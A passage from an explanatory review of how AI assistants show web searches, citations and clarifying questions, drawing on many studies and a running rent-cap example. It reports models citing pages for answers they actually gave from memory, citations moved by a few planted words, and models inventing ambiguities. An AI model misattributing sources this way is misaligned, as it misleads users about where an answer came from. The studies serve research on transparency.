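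GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and on only 1% of the general ones. This looks like good awareness of what they did not know. But 117 of the news questions contained a time cue, such as "recent", "latest", "November" or a year from 2024 onwards, compared with one of the 200 general questions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan compared search rates on news questions with and without these cues:

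| Product | News questions with a time cue | News questions without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62% | 66% |

The first three products searched more often when the question contained a time cue, so the explanation "my knowledge may be out of date" may partly describe a reaction to a word. Reacting to such words is often sensible, since someone who asks for the latest figure probably wants a new one. But a product that depends on them will fail to search when a question about recent events doesn't contain one.

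Time cues can't fully explain when the models searched, because GPT-5 mini and Grok searched more often on news questions without these words than on general questions. They may have detected that they lacked the facts, or reacted to other features of the wording, such as exact prices and unfamiliar names. The study also did not vary the cues while keeping the rest of the question the same, so questions with cues may have differed in other ways. A stronger test would include the metal price question with and without the date, and would add "recent" to questions whose answers never change.

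The measurements have other weaknesses. Pathirage and Srijomkwan inferred searches from the structure of each product's output and did not keep the raw responses needed to check this. Their indicator for Gemini 2.5 Flash was positive every time, so they excluded that model from the comparisons. The indicator for Claude 3.5 Haiku was unverified. In many of its recorded searches, the model declined to answer and mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date, which suggests that the search results may never have reached the final answer.

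The researchers also meant to tell every model to search only for current information or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini never received that instruction. The models that did receive it may have searched in response to the word "recent" because they were following it. Each product answered each question only once, some of the answer keys were wrong, and all five models are now old. The results show how wording can affect a search decision, but not how strongly it affects today's leading products.

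### Searches that never ran

Failing to search can leave the user with a confident answer that is out of date, which is worse than losing a few seconds to a needless search. Kale tested four models on 288 questions, such as "Who is the current CEO of Company X?", whose answers had changed after the models' training ended. The models failed to search on 6% to 12.5% of these questions, even though the questions used phrases such as "currently" or "as of now". None of the answers they gave without searching were right, which was almost inevitable given how the questions were chosen. Searching did not always produce a right answer either, since no model got more than 72% of all the questions right.

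A missing search is harder to show than a completed one because there is no event to display. When a system answers from memory, the user sees an ordinary reply and has to notice that no search took place. The user may have turned search off, the account may have reached its limit, or the search tool may have failed, and software can report each of these causes exactly. If search was available but the model never wrote a search call, the log does not show whether it considered searching.

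Justifying not searching is even harder. The only direct way to check the claim that a search would not have changed the answer is to run the search that the system was trying to avoid.

A system could at least display "answered from memory, no search" when a search was likely to have helped. This would be more useful than showing the label on every reply written without a search. In the real conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, only about 6% of ChatGPT's replies and 3% of Claude's involved a web search, so the label would have appeared on nearly every reply, including greetings and poems, and users would probably have learned to ignore it.

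Researchers can partly predict missed and needless tool calls from a model's activations. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reports that, in small Qwen models, a detector identified missed calls fairly well before the model began its reasoning trace. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well it ranks real cases above others, was between 0.81 and 0.93. For needless calls, the score in one model rose from 0.08 before the reasoning to 0.68 at the end, so the reasoning itself may help to cause them. This qualifies the finding of Esakkiraja and colleagues that tool decisions are largely readable before reasoning starts. In their tests, the early reading matched the one at the end of the reasoning over 80% of the time, so some decisions may change during reasoning.

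*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) gives another reason to study why a system did not search. It traces tool calls to an internal pattern and concludes that the long instructions surrounding a request create a tendency to call a tool, which the meaning of some requests then suppresses. If web search works this way, a search may happen only because nothing in the question suppressed it, and it would be more informative to know what suppressed a search that did not happen. For now, only researchers with access to a model's internals can look for that cause. A developer with a reliable detector of missed searches would usually do better to run the search than to display a warning.

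### What products display

The cues described in the documentation for current products show that a search happened, but not the reason for that particular search. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. Users can also select search themselves, or regenerate an existing response with web results. Regenerating is a good remedy for a missed search, but the user has to suspect that the first answer was out of date. After a search, ChatGPT can include citations in the text, which users can select to view the source.

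Mistral's *web search* documentation describes a globe icon next to the response, links in the text and a button that opens a list of all the sources. According to the page, the globe confirms that the assistant used web data. This is a stronger claim than saying a search ran, since a model can run a search and then answer without using the results.

No published user study appears to have tested the effect of telling users why a system searched. For example, nobody seems to have compared "searched because this law may have changed" with a plain "searched the web" notice and measured whether people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nobody seems to have tested whether people notice when the stated reason is false, either.

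The closest study is *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026). Twenty people, recruited from students at a London university, used Microsoft's Copilot to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants did not feel the need to check them. Many believed the phrasing of a question affected the answer, and the results on time cues suggest they were partly right. Seymour and colleagues also cite earlier research in which ordinary search engines' limited explanations did not seem to change how people thought the engines worked. A one-line reason for searching might also do little to change how users think a system works.

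The query may be more useful to display than the reason, because a reader can compare it with the question. Kale examined samples of wrong answers that followed a search and found that a badly written query was to blame for 39% to 60% of them, depending on the model and question set. One question asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016. The model searched for "OKF CEO", which left out the year, and answered with Renata Avila instead of Pavel Richter. A "searched the web" notice would have made that answer look well supported, but someone who saw the query could have noticed the missing year.

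## Do citations show where an answer came from?

A search query shows what the system looked for, but not which of the pages it found affected the answer. A citation does not reliably show this either. Suppose the tenant reads that the rent cap takes effect on 1 July, followed by a link to the city's housing page. The tenant will probably assume that the page exists, that it gives 1 July as the date, and that the system took the date from it. But the link may lead nowhere, the page may give another date, or the page may give 1 July although the model learned that date in training and never used the page.

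Software can test whether a link opens, and a person or a program can compare the page with the answer. Telling whether the page caused the answer is harder, because that depends on what happened inside the model.

Some citations are dead links or invented references. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) scored the quality of 1,517 references collected from nine assistants in July 2025, and gave dead or invented ones the lowest marks for accuracy and relevance. On a scale from 1 to 4, ChatGPT's references averaged 3.25 for accuracy and Qwen's 2.27. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave exactly ten references every time, probably because of a fixed setting, so a long list of links doesn't necessarily mean that the evidence is strong.

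The list of citations can also leave out pages that mattered. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research that distinguishes the pages a system apparently visited from those it cited, and warns against treating citations as a complete record of what the system retrieved.

### Citing a page for something the model already knew

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguished whether a document supports an answer from whether it caused the system to give that answer. In their example of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the system retrieves two documents. One begins "The capital of Germany is Berlin", the other begins "Berlin has the best night-life", and the system answers "Berlin".

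If the model took the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. But almost any language model can name the capital of Germany from memory, so it might produce "Berlin" first, then find a document that agrees and cite that. The reader would see the same answer and citation, and the document would support the answer equally well. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. Post-rationalisation can also produce a wrong citation, if the model cites the night-life document only because the word "Berlin" appears there.

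They define a citation as faithful if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A citation that correctly identifies the cause of an answer can still fail this definition. For example, if the model misread a page, that page would have caused the answer without supporting it.

Some systems write the answer first and then search for pages to cite, so they can meet the definition only by accident. Systems that write the answer and its citations together, with the documents already in the input, might meet it, but this isn't guaranteed.

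### Changing the page and asking again

One way to test whether the housing page produced the answer is to remove it from the model's input and ask the tenant's question again. If the date changes or disappears, the page probably mattered. If the answer is still 1 July, the date may have come from the model's memory or another page. It may also have come from the housing page the first time, and from memory only after the page was removed. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, found that the effect of removing one passage was a poor guide to whether an answer came from memory. This measure scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

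Altering the retrieved passages is more informative. Abbas and colleagues looked for a fact, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the false answer had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had relied on memory. The researchers discarded cases where the model gave neither.

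The share of answers that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Within the Qwen family it tended to rise with size, probably because larger models remember more. It also depended on how far the researchers moved the date:

| Size of the change | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
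| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model may reject a very implausible date and answer from memory, even though it would have used the page if the date had been right. So the smallest change to the page is probably the best guide to ordinary use.

In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer included both the altered date and the date from its training, with a note that the source seemed wrong. Such a reply would be useful to the tenant because it shows a conflict that a citation alone would hide.

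In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, close to the rate for answers from the passages. A citation therefore does not show readers whether an answer came from memory or from the passages.

Automatic citation checkers usually test only whether the cited passage supports the answer. Abbas and colleagues tried four on the altered passages, and none did better than chance at telling answers from memory apart from answers based on the passages. They argue that this happens because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. That explanation fits ordinary use, where the true date is on the page, but not this test. The researchers had removed the true date from every passage, so the checkers should have flagged answers from memory as contradicting the cited page. The result may therefore show only that the checkers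 were bad at comparing dates.

### Planting words on the wrong page

Wallat and colleagues had used a different test. They left the supporting page unchanged and tried to get the model to cite another document instead, by adding a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of that document and asking the question again. A few words without context do not support a claim, so a model that cites a document because it used the content should ignore them.

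The test used Cohere's Command R+, a large model trained to give answers with citations. Among answers that repeated the original phrase, 12% cited the doctored document when it came from a random topic, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the answer had already cited it for something else.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with smaller open models and added a control. In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in its input.

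A change to the input can affect citations for reasons that have nothing to do with the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore also measured how often the model cited the same document without the planted words, and subtracted:

effect of planting = citation rate with the words − citation rate without them

For relevant but uncited documents, the citation rate without the planted words is zero by definition, so subtracting it makes no difference. The control matters for documents that were chosen because the answer already cited them elsewhere, since their rate without the planted words is 100%. After planting, the model cited these documents somewhere in its answer only 79% to 90% of the time, so the planted words did not make citation more likely. Without the control, those figures would look like very strong evidence of post-rationalisation. The 55% figure from Wallat and colleagues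 had no such control, so it may have the same flaw.

Khan and Bhuyan's main results are for relevant documents that the model had not cited. They show how often the citation for a claim moved to the doctored document:

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
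| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results for the original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. That fits two of the three sets, but combining all three gives 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. The rate was much lower on web pages, so a single figure can't describe a model in general. The passages and the answer lengths both differed, so the study can't show which mattered.

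The other three models in the table are versions of the original that developers trained to search by rewarding right answers. None cited more faithfully than the original. Search-R1 and ReSearch showed no significant difference on any question set, while R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth, by 3 points. The study was large enough to detect an improvement of about 7 points, but could have missed a smaller one. The lack of improvement makes sense because a model that gives the right answer but cites the wrong page still earns the full reward. Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test during training to penalise a model whenever its citation follows the planted words.

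Every model received the same five passages and none could search, which kept the comparison fair but is not how the search models normally work. Search-R1 declined to answer about half of the QAMPARI questions in this setup. The results might differ when a model chooses its own pages.

There is also a more basic doubt about what the test measures. A model that cites the cartoon page once the words are on it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check cases by hand to see how often it applied. A moved citation also does not show that the answer came from memory, since the model could have taken Ledger's name from the Ledger article both times and then cited the wrong page. The test shows that a few matching words can determine which page a model cites. A model that answers first and then finds the right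 page to cite would pass, so one in seven is not an estimate of how many citations are unfaithful in everyday use.

### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for the mechanism. They asked it simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and supplied one document each time. In one run the document contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda"), and in the other it was a similar sentence about something else. The model's instructions were to cite the document only if it had used it. The researchers then copied activations from one run into the other, one part of the network at a time. They measured how far each copy shifted the model between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence.

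Many small parts of the model contributed to citing, and none controlled it alone. It was much easier to stop the model from citing by disrupting one part than to make it cite by restoring one. Early in the network, the model appeared to mark the word "Uganda" in the question as having already occurred in the document. Copying that word's activation from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both.

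If the model had cited the document because it took the answer from it, the activations at the answer, "Kampala", should have been among the strongest influences on the citation, but they were not. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model decides whether to cite through a separate process that runs alongside the one producing the answer and relies heavily on matching names.

This would help explain why planted words can change which document a model cites. It would also be a problem for the tenant, because a page that names the right city and mentions rent caps could be cited even if it doesn't give the date. But van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not show that the two processes are separate. They also studied one small model with one document at a time, where matching the name was enough to tell a relevant document from an irrelevant one.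 A more careful process might appear in harder cases.

### Claims of authority without a link

Many chatbot answers appeal to authority without linking to a source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations, one shared by users and one recorded with their consent. In each exchange, the assistant made a claim or recommendation that someone could check, and the user replied to it. The study's software detected an appeal to authority, such as "research suggests" or a mention of experts, in 31.9% of the answers, but only 1.33% of the answers contained a web address.

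The comparison overstates the gap. A reviewer checked about 20 of the detected appeals to authority and judged 67% of them to be real, which would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%. This correction is rough because the sample was so small, and nobody measured how many appeals the software missed.

The records also omit much of what users saw. The ChatGPT and Gemini records had no separate field for sources, so a link in a side panel would be missing. Even for Perplexity, whose records have such fields, about 40% of answers that appeared to cite something had no source attached. The study therefore cannot show how often users saw no link. It does show that appeals to authority and web addresses rarely appeared together more often than chance would predict. A transparency measure that counted "according to official guidance" as a source would give systems higher scores for sounding well informed.

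Users asked for support or disputed the claim after 28.7% of the answers. After the rest, they carried on without visibly questioning the claim, though some may have checked elsewhere, which the records would not show. Both responses were more common after answers that contained a web address. A link may give people something specific to question, or assistants may supply links on topics that people argue about. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

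### How often people open the source

A supporting source helps a reader only if someone checks it. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing records to study the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. When a page had a summary, people clicked on a source cited in it in just 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. The difference in clicks on ordinary results remained after the researchers controlled for features of the query, though people may still have had easier questions when a summary appeared.

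People often have no need to open a source, for example to check the capital of Germany. But Ouyang and Narechania found that people opened few sources even when asked to judge accuracy. They had 12 students evaluate answers from nine assistants and did not mention the references to them. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but clicked on only about 12% of them and moved the cursor over about 22%. Average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most of the assistants, including some with poor references. Participants also left most links unopened in a larger experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which links helped people reject wrong answers.

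A citation can affect readers who don't open the link. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), whom Biswas and Lin cite, found that citations can raise trust even when they give weak support. A reader who opens the source still has to compare it with the claim, and participants in the experiment by Łajewska and colleagues showed little sign of noticing mismatches.

Showing the relevant passage beside the answer would make that comparison easier. In Warren and colleagues' interviews about confidence displays, one mock-up opened a panel with excerpts from the cited page when the user clicked a citation, and another did so when the user clicked a highlighted part of the answer. The students preferred hovering to clicking, which gives some reason to expect that people would use such previews more than full pages. The later experiment with 5,151 people showed source icons only in still images, so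 it could not test such previews.

### Matching each claim to evidence

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a more ambitious display for researchers who ask questions about scientific papers. A language model first splits each paper into separate claims, and software finds sentences in the paper that may support them. When the user asks a question, one model writes an answer and another splits it into claims. The system then pairs claims in the answer with claims in the papers that mean the same thing, and flags evidence in the answer that does not resemble anything in the papers. The user can click a claim to see its match.

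PaperTrail also lists relevant claims in the papers that the answer left out, which ordinary citations cannot do. In the tenant's case, an omitted claim might be that the cap does not cover buildings less than ten years old. An answer that left this out could mislead the tenant even if every sentence in it had a supporting source.

Twenty-six researchers at NASA used PaperTrail for one task and, for another, a simpler display that showed the source text behind a sentence when they clicked on it. In both tasks, they edited a text of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They rated their trust in the model at 3.68 out of 7 after using PaperTrail and 4.22 after using the simpler display. But they didn't edit the text more with PaperTrail. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler display,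 a difference well within chance. They also found PaperTrail harder to use.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe this as a gap between trust and behaviour, and the participants' comments suggest that time pressure was one reason for it. The researchers had told them to aim for 20 minutes per task, and a new question took about 90 seconds to answer. More than half mentioned the lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

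The study measured how much people edited, not whether their edits were right, so it does not show whether PaperTrail helped them find errors. A good draft should need few changes. Lower trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the model too much. The matching can also go wrong if the system fails to extract a claim, which could make a sound statement in the answer appear unsupported. In one test, the method recovered 88% of the claims that human readers had marked in biomedical abstracts, but in another it recovered only 62% of reference claims written by a model.

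PaperTrail compares the finished answer with the papers, so a match is evidence that the papers support the answer, but not that the model used them to write it. An answer written entirely from the model's memory could match perfectly.

### When the cause matters

A citation that supports the answer may be good enough for a tenant who only wants to know when the cap begins. If the city's page gives 1 July, the tenant has good reason to believe the date, whether or not the model used the page. A citation to the current law would be better than one to an outdated page, even if the model had used only the outdated page. This applies Fok and Weld's argument about explanations to sources.

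An unfaithful citation can be stronger evidence than a faithful one. Suppose the page is right 90% of the time and the model's memory 80% of the time, with independent errors. If the system copies a date from the page, the date is right 90% of the time. If it instead recalls a date from memory and the page agrees, the date is right at least 72 out of 74 times, or about 97%, because both sources are right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 2%.

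The calculation fails if the model learned the date from that same page during training, because the two errors would not be independent. It also fails if the system searches several pages for one that agrees with the model's answer. Suppose one official page gives 1 January and another gives 1 July. If the model's answer is July, the system could cite the second page and omit the first. The tenant would open the link, find the date and stop checking, without learning that the pages conflict. So how the system chose a citation can matter even to someone who cares only about the date, unless they also search for pages that disagree.

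The cause of an answer matters more directly to anyone who wants to predict or correct the system. If the city fixes a mistake on its page, a system that reads the page will start giving the right date, while one that answers from memory may keep giving the wrong one. A developer investigating a wrong answer needs to know whether to replace a document or deal with what the model learned in training. The cause also matters somewhat to regular users, because a system that actually reads current pages deserves more trust when they ask about a new law next month.

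If citations are meant to show where an answer came from, a system that answers from memory should not credit a page. Wallat and colleagues suggest it should cite itself or give no citation. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) developed a version of the first option in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*. Their system can quote a retrieved document or write out what it remembers as a separate reference, with a score for how likely that reference is to be true. To set the scores for training, they had the model write several passages from memory and counted how many contained the right answer.

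A label such as "from memory, 60% confident" would warn the tenant that the date did not come from a page. But a model could misapply this label as easily as any other citation, since the training checks whether a reference supports the answer, not whether the answer came from it. Shen and colleagues also select training examples partly for how convincing their references are, based on qualities such as tone and objectivity. If a model wrote a remembered passage in the style of an official source and listed it beside real sources, the tenant could believe that it came from a real page.

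## What does a clarifying question tell the user?

Unlike citations, a clarifying question comes before the answer. If the system asks "Which city is the flat in?", the tenant learns that the date depends on the city and that the system has not assumed one. The tenant may also infer that nothing else is missing, which could be wrong because the date might also depend on the age of the building.

The tenant can infer very little from the absence of a clarifying question. When Baan and colleagues gave six models questions without special instructions, the models asked for clarification or declined on only 3% of them, although 58.5% were ambiguous. More reasoning may not make models ask more often. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when they set its reasoning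 effort above "low".

### When asking is right

Baan and colleagues list four conditions that make a clarifying question ideal:

1. A direct answer would have been wrong.
2. The question is relevant and the user can answer it.
3. The model could not have reached the right answer without the user's reply, for example by searching.
4. The model knows the answer once the user has replied.

The rent-cap question can meet all four conditions. Without knowing the city, the system has to guess and may be wrong. The tenant knows where the flat is, and searching rent laws won't reveal it. Once the tenant names the city, the system can give the date if it knows that city's law.

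The last condition often failed in tests by Baan and colleagues. They gave each model a question that spelled out the intended meaning, as if the user had already answered a perfect clarifying question. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 68.7%, but Qwen3-8B's rose only from 33.1% to 33.7%. Qwen3-8B mostly lacked the facts, so asking users what they meant would have taken their time for almost no benefit.

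A system also has to decide whether to ask a clarifying question without knowing whether its direct answer would be wrong. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system therefore uses estimates, and asks if the expected improvement from the user's reply, minus the effort of the exchange, is worth more than answering immediately. Unlike earlier methods, it accounts for the possibility that the user will correct a wrong answer without being asked.

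Suppose the system estimates an 80% chance that the tenant lives in city A and a 20% chance of city B, and a wrong date would waste an hour. Asking saves an average of 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) found that people in a product-search experiment took about 7 seconds to answer each question, so asking is worthwhile. But the system could instead reply, "In city A, the cap takes effect on 1 July." If a tenant in city B would notice the mistake and correct it in 20 seconds, answering first takes an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4 seconds of the tenant's time, which is less than asking. This works only because the answer names the city, since a tenant in city B would have no reason to object to "The cap takes effect on 1 July."

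Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method on simulated household tasks, such as making breakfast for someone with unstated preferences. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask them, which satisfied 44%. However, language models played the users. Real users might overlook a wrong assumption or not bother to correct it.

Real users also give wrong replies. In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, people read a product description and then answered questions about the product from memory. Between 12% and 17% of their replies contradicted the description, and about 10% were "not sure". When the system relied on these replies instead of the correct ones, people answered an average of 21 questions per product instead of 11. The share who reported stopping because they were tired of the questions rose from 14% to 34%. The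 tenant probably knows the city but could easily be wrong about when the building was finished.

### Ambiguous for one model but not for another

*What Is a Clarification?*, a paper from October 2026, distinguishes questions that are ambiguous in themselves from questions that are ambiguous for a particular model. For example, the answer to "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows both answers should ask which film the user means, but a model that knows only one has no other answer to offer. On this view, a model should ask only if it can reliably give different answers to different readings of the question, reply directly if it has a single answer, and abstain if it has none.

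The researchers estimate this set of answers with a method called CircleClar. The model lists possible answers, writes a more specific question to fit each one, and answers each specific question several times. The method keeps an answer only if the model reliably repeats it. For the tenant, the model might list 1 January and 1 July, and write "When does the rent cap in city A take effect?" to fit the first. The method keeps 1 January if the model then gives that date nearly every time, and drops it as a probable guess if the answers vary. If both dates remain, the system should ask which city the tenant means.

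In most tests, this method chose between answering, asking and abstaining better than a model that had only been told the rule. Finding the full set of answers was harder. On the larger collection of factual questions, the method found exactly the right set for GPT-5.5 only 20% of the time, although errors in the answer key explain some of the misses. The check also cannot detect an error when a model gives the same wrong date every time.

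If the model has only city A's date and cannot search, it should answer without asking under the October rule. Asking doesn't meet all four conditions from Baan and colleagues either. The first condition fails if the tenant lives in city A, because the direct answer is right, and the fourth fails if the tenant lives in city B, because the model still lacks that city's date after the reply.

But a question would still help the tenant in city B, because the system could then decline instead of giving another city's date. Both accounts leave out this benefit because they count only the right answers that a question makes possible, though the October paper lists as a limitation that it excludes readings a model can recognise but not answer. The system could also protect this tenant without asking a question by replying, "In city A, the cap takes effect on 1 July. I don't have the date for other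 cities."

### Questions that come from the model's confusion

A clarifying question usually implies that the user left something out, but sometimes the model asks one because it is unsure of the facts. In belief-augmented generation, a method from Baan and colleagues, the model reads ten of its own sampled replies before deciding what to do. If some replies give a date for city A and others give a date for city B, the model can usefully ask which city the user means. If the replies give different dates without any context, the model may invent an ambiguity to explain the difference. In one example, sampled replies named different actors for the same film character, and models asked about nonexistent adaptations of the film.

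Similarly, a model unsure whether one city's cap begins in January or July might ask, "Do you mean the cap for new tenancies or for existing ones?" If the law makes no such distinction, the tenant would wrongly conclude that the cap has two starting dates and that their original question was vague. The model's question would accurately reflect the spread of its replies but mislead the tenant about the law.

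Models may often ask for clarification when the original question is clear. When models using belief-augmented generation chose to ask, the original question was ambiguous between 55% and 64% of the time, depending on the model. Since 58.5% of all the questions were ambiguous, the models were hardly better than chance at picking them out. Annotators may have missed some ambiguities, but users could not safely treat a clarifying question from these models as evidence that their original question was unclear.

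The effect of the user's reply can also suggest why the model was uncertain. Baan and colleagues sampled new answers after each clarifying exchange and measured how much less varied they were. Variety fell by 54% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 14% to 20% for four other models, and by only 1.7% for OLMo3-7B. If a model remains almost as uncertain after the reply, its doubt was probably about the facts. A developer could test for this before asking the user, by supplying each possible reply and checking whether the model's answers become consistent.

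### Questions that users overlook

Users also have to recognize a clarifying question as one. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied people who asked chatbots about their own health. In the first study, one chatbot asked questions for at least four turns before answering, while another answered immediately and then asked questions. Eight of ten participants preferred the chatbot that asked first, and all ten answered its questions.

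In the second study, the chatbot gave long answers with questions at the end or in the middle, and only one of ten participants directly answered any. Some had not noticed the questions, and one described them as "rhetorical questions to consider". The researchers later put the questions and the answer in separate columns. In a comparison with 130 people, participants found this version more helpful and better suited to their situation than an ordinary chatbot, but had no clear preference about which to use in future. The study did not measure whether the answers were right or whether people noticed errors in them.

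### What people check after answering

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how clarifying questions affect the way people check the response that follows. Each of the 180 participants received three of six everyday scenarios, such as choosing a flat, planning a trip or buying a smart lock. Half got a recommendation immediately, and the other half first answered two multiple-choice questions.

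Each scenario involved three decisions, each with a firm requirement and an open preference. In the smart-lock scenario, for example, someone had to install the lock within a week, but participants could choose whether to do it themselves. Each participant saw three scenarios. The recommendation met every requirement in one of them and broke one requirement in each of the other two. A wrong recommendation might follow a participant's choice to install the lock themselves but include a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the mistake by comparing the recommendation with the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen.

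| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| All responses accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct responses accepted | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong responses accepted | 39% | 52% |
| Acceptance gap | 22 points | 24 points |
| Average review time | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions raised acceptance of correct responses by 15 points and of wrong ones by 13. The acceptance gap therefore grew by only 2 points, so people accepted more responses without becoming noticeably better at telling right from wrong. The study was too small to rule out a moderate change in the gap in either direction, since the margin of error on that change would be about 17 points even if every judgement were independent.

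Accepting more responses can still be useful if the system is usually right. On these figures, the questions add 15 correct decisions for every 100 right responses and remove 13 for every 100 wrong ones, so they help overall if the system is right more than about 46% of the time. In the experiment, only a third of the responses were right, which is below that threshold.

The acceptance gap is also a less exact measure here than in a quiz, because a participant could reasonably reject a response that met every requirement. Participants who answered questions received recommendations that matched their stated preferences, while the others received options chosen at random. Requests for a change based on personal taste fell from 19% of responses to 11%. Some of the extra acceptance of correct responses therefore reflects better recommendations. Accepting more wrong responses is harder to justify,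 because each one broke a requirement that the participant had read.

Whether people accepted a response with an error also depended on what the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of responses when the error was in something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They also described the error less often in their requests for changes, in 23% of cases compared with 37%. People accepted 76% of correct responses, so the acceptance gap was 16 points for errors in things the assistant had asked about and 33 points for errors elsewhere. The overall gap of 24 points does not show this difference.

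Zheng and colleagues suggest two explanations. People in conversation ask and answer questions until they understand each other well enough to continue, so a completed exchange about installation may make the whole matter seem settled. Or people may look less closely at a paragraph because it follows their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the questions and the tailored recommendations came together. Another experiment could isolate the effect of the exchange by including the preferences in one group's original request and asking another group about the same preferences.

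Participants' ratings fit the first explanation. After answering questions, they felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, but their trust in the assistant did not differ significantly. They seem to have changed their view of how much work remained on this task rather than their view of the assistant in general.

Zheng and colleagues tested only one kind of error in their main experiment, and an error that is harder to spot might produce different results. In their pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a factual error that contradicted a source. The main experiment therefore left out factual errors, such as a wrong date for a rent cap. The scenarios also had no consequences for participants, who might check more carefully before signing a real lease.

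### Giving a reason for the question

Each option in this experiment's questions stated an advantage and a drawback, such as avoiding a visit charge but having to deal with a door that sticks. The questions didn't explain why the assistant needed to know or which requirements it had already checked. The results therefore don't show how people would respond to an explanation such as "I'm asking because the date differs between cities."

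Older rule-based systems could easily explain why they asked a question. ArtInt's *Why Did the System Ask a Question?*, a passage from an online textbook on artificial intelligence, describes systems that ask for a fact because one of their rules requires it and can display that rule as the reason. According to the textbook, an irrelevant question is usually a symptom of a deeper problem, so the reason can also help developers find faults. A language model has no such rule to display, and any reason it gives for a question may be as unfaithful as its other explanations.

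No published study appears to have compared clarifying questions with and without a stated reason for asking and measured whether people then made better decisions. The closest experiment tested explanations of how a system had used people's replies. Schott, Hienert and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Say Again?*, had 135 people use a chatbot that asked what they wanted in a laptop and then recommended one. Some participants saw notes beside the laptop's features that read "You said... So I searched for..." One note quoted a request for something "rather small and portable" and explained that the system had searched for screens of 15 inches or less.

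People who saw these notes agreed more strongly that the system had explained its recommendation, with an average rating of 3.96 out of 5 compared with 3.04 without notes. But the notes did not significantly change their confidence in their decision, their rating of the system's usefulness or their intention to buy. The researchers did not plant errors, so the study can't show whether the notes would help people catch a misunderstanding. They plausibly could, since someone who had wanted a 16-inch screen would see where the search went wrong.

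About 15% of the people who saw the notes complained that the notes were obvious. Most of these people had given exact figures, which left the system little to interpret. A system could therefore save such notes for vague replies. For example, if the tenant answered "just outside the city", it would help to see which local authority the system had chosen.

### Showing what remains open

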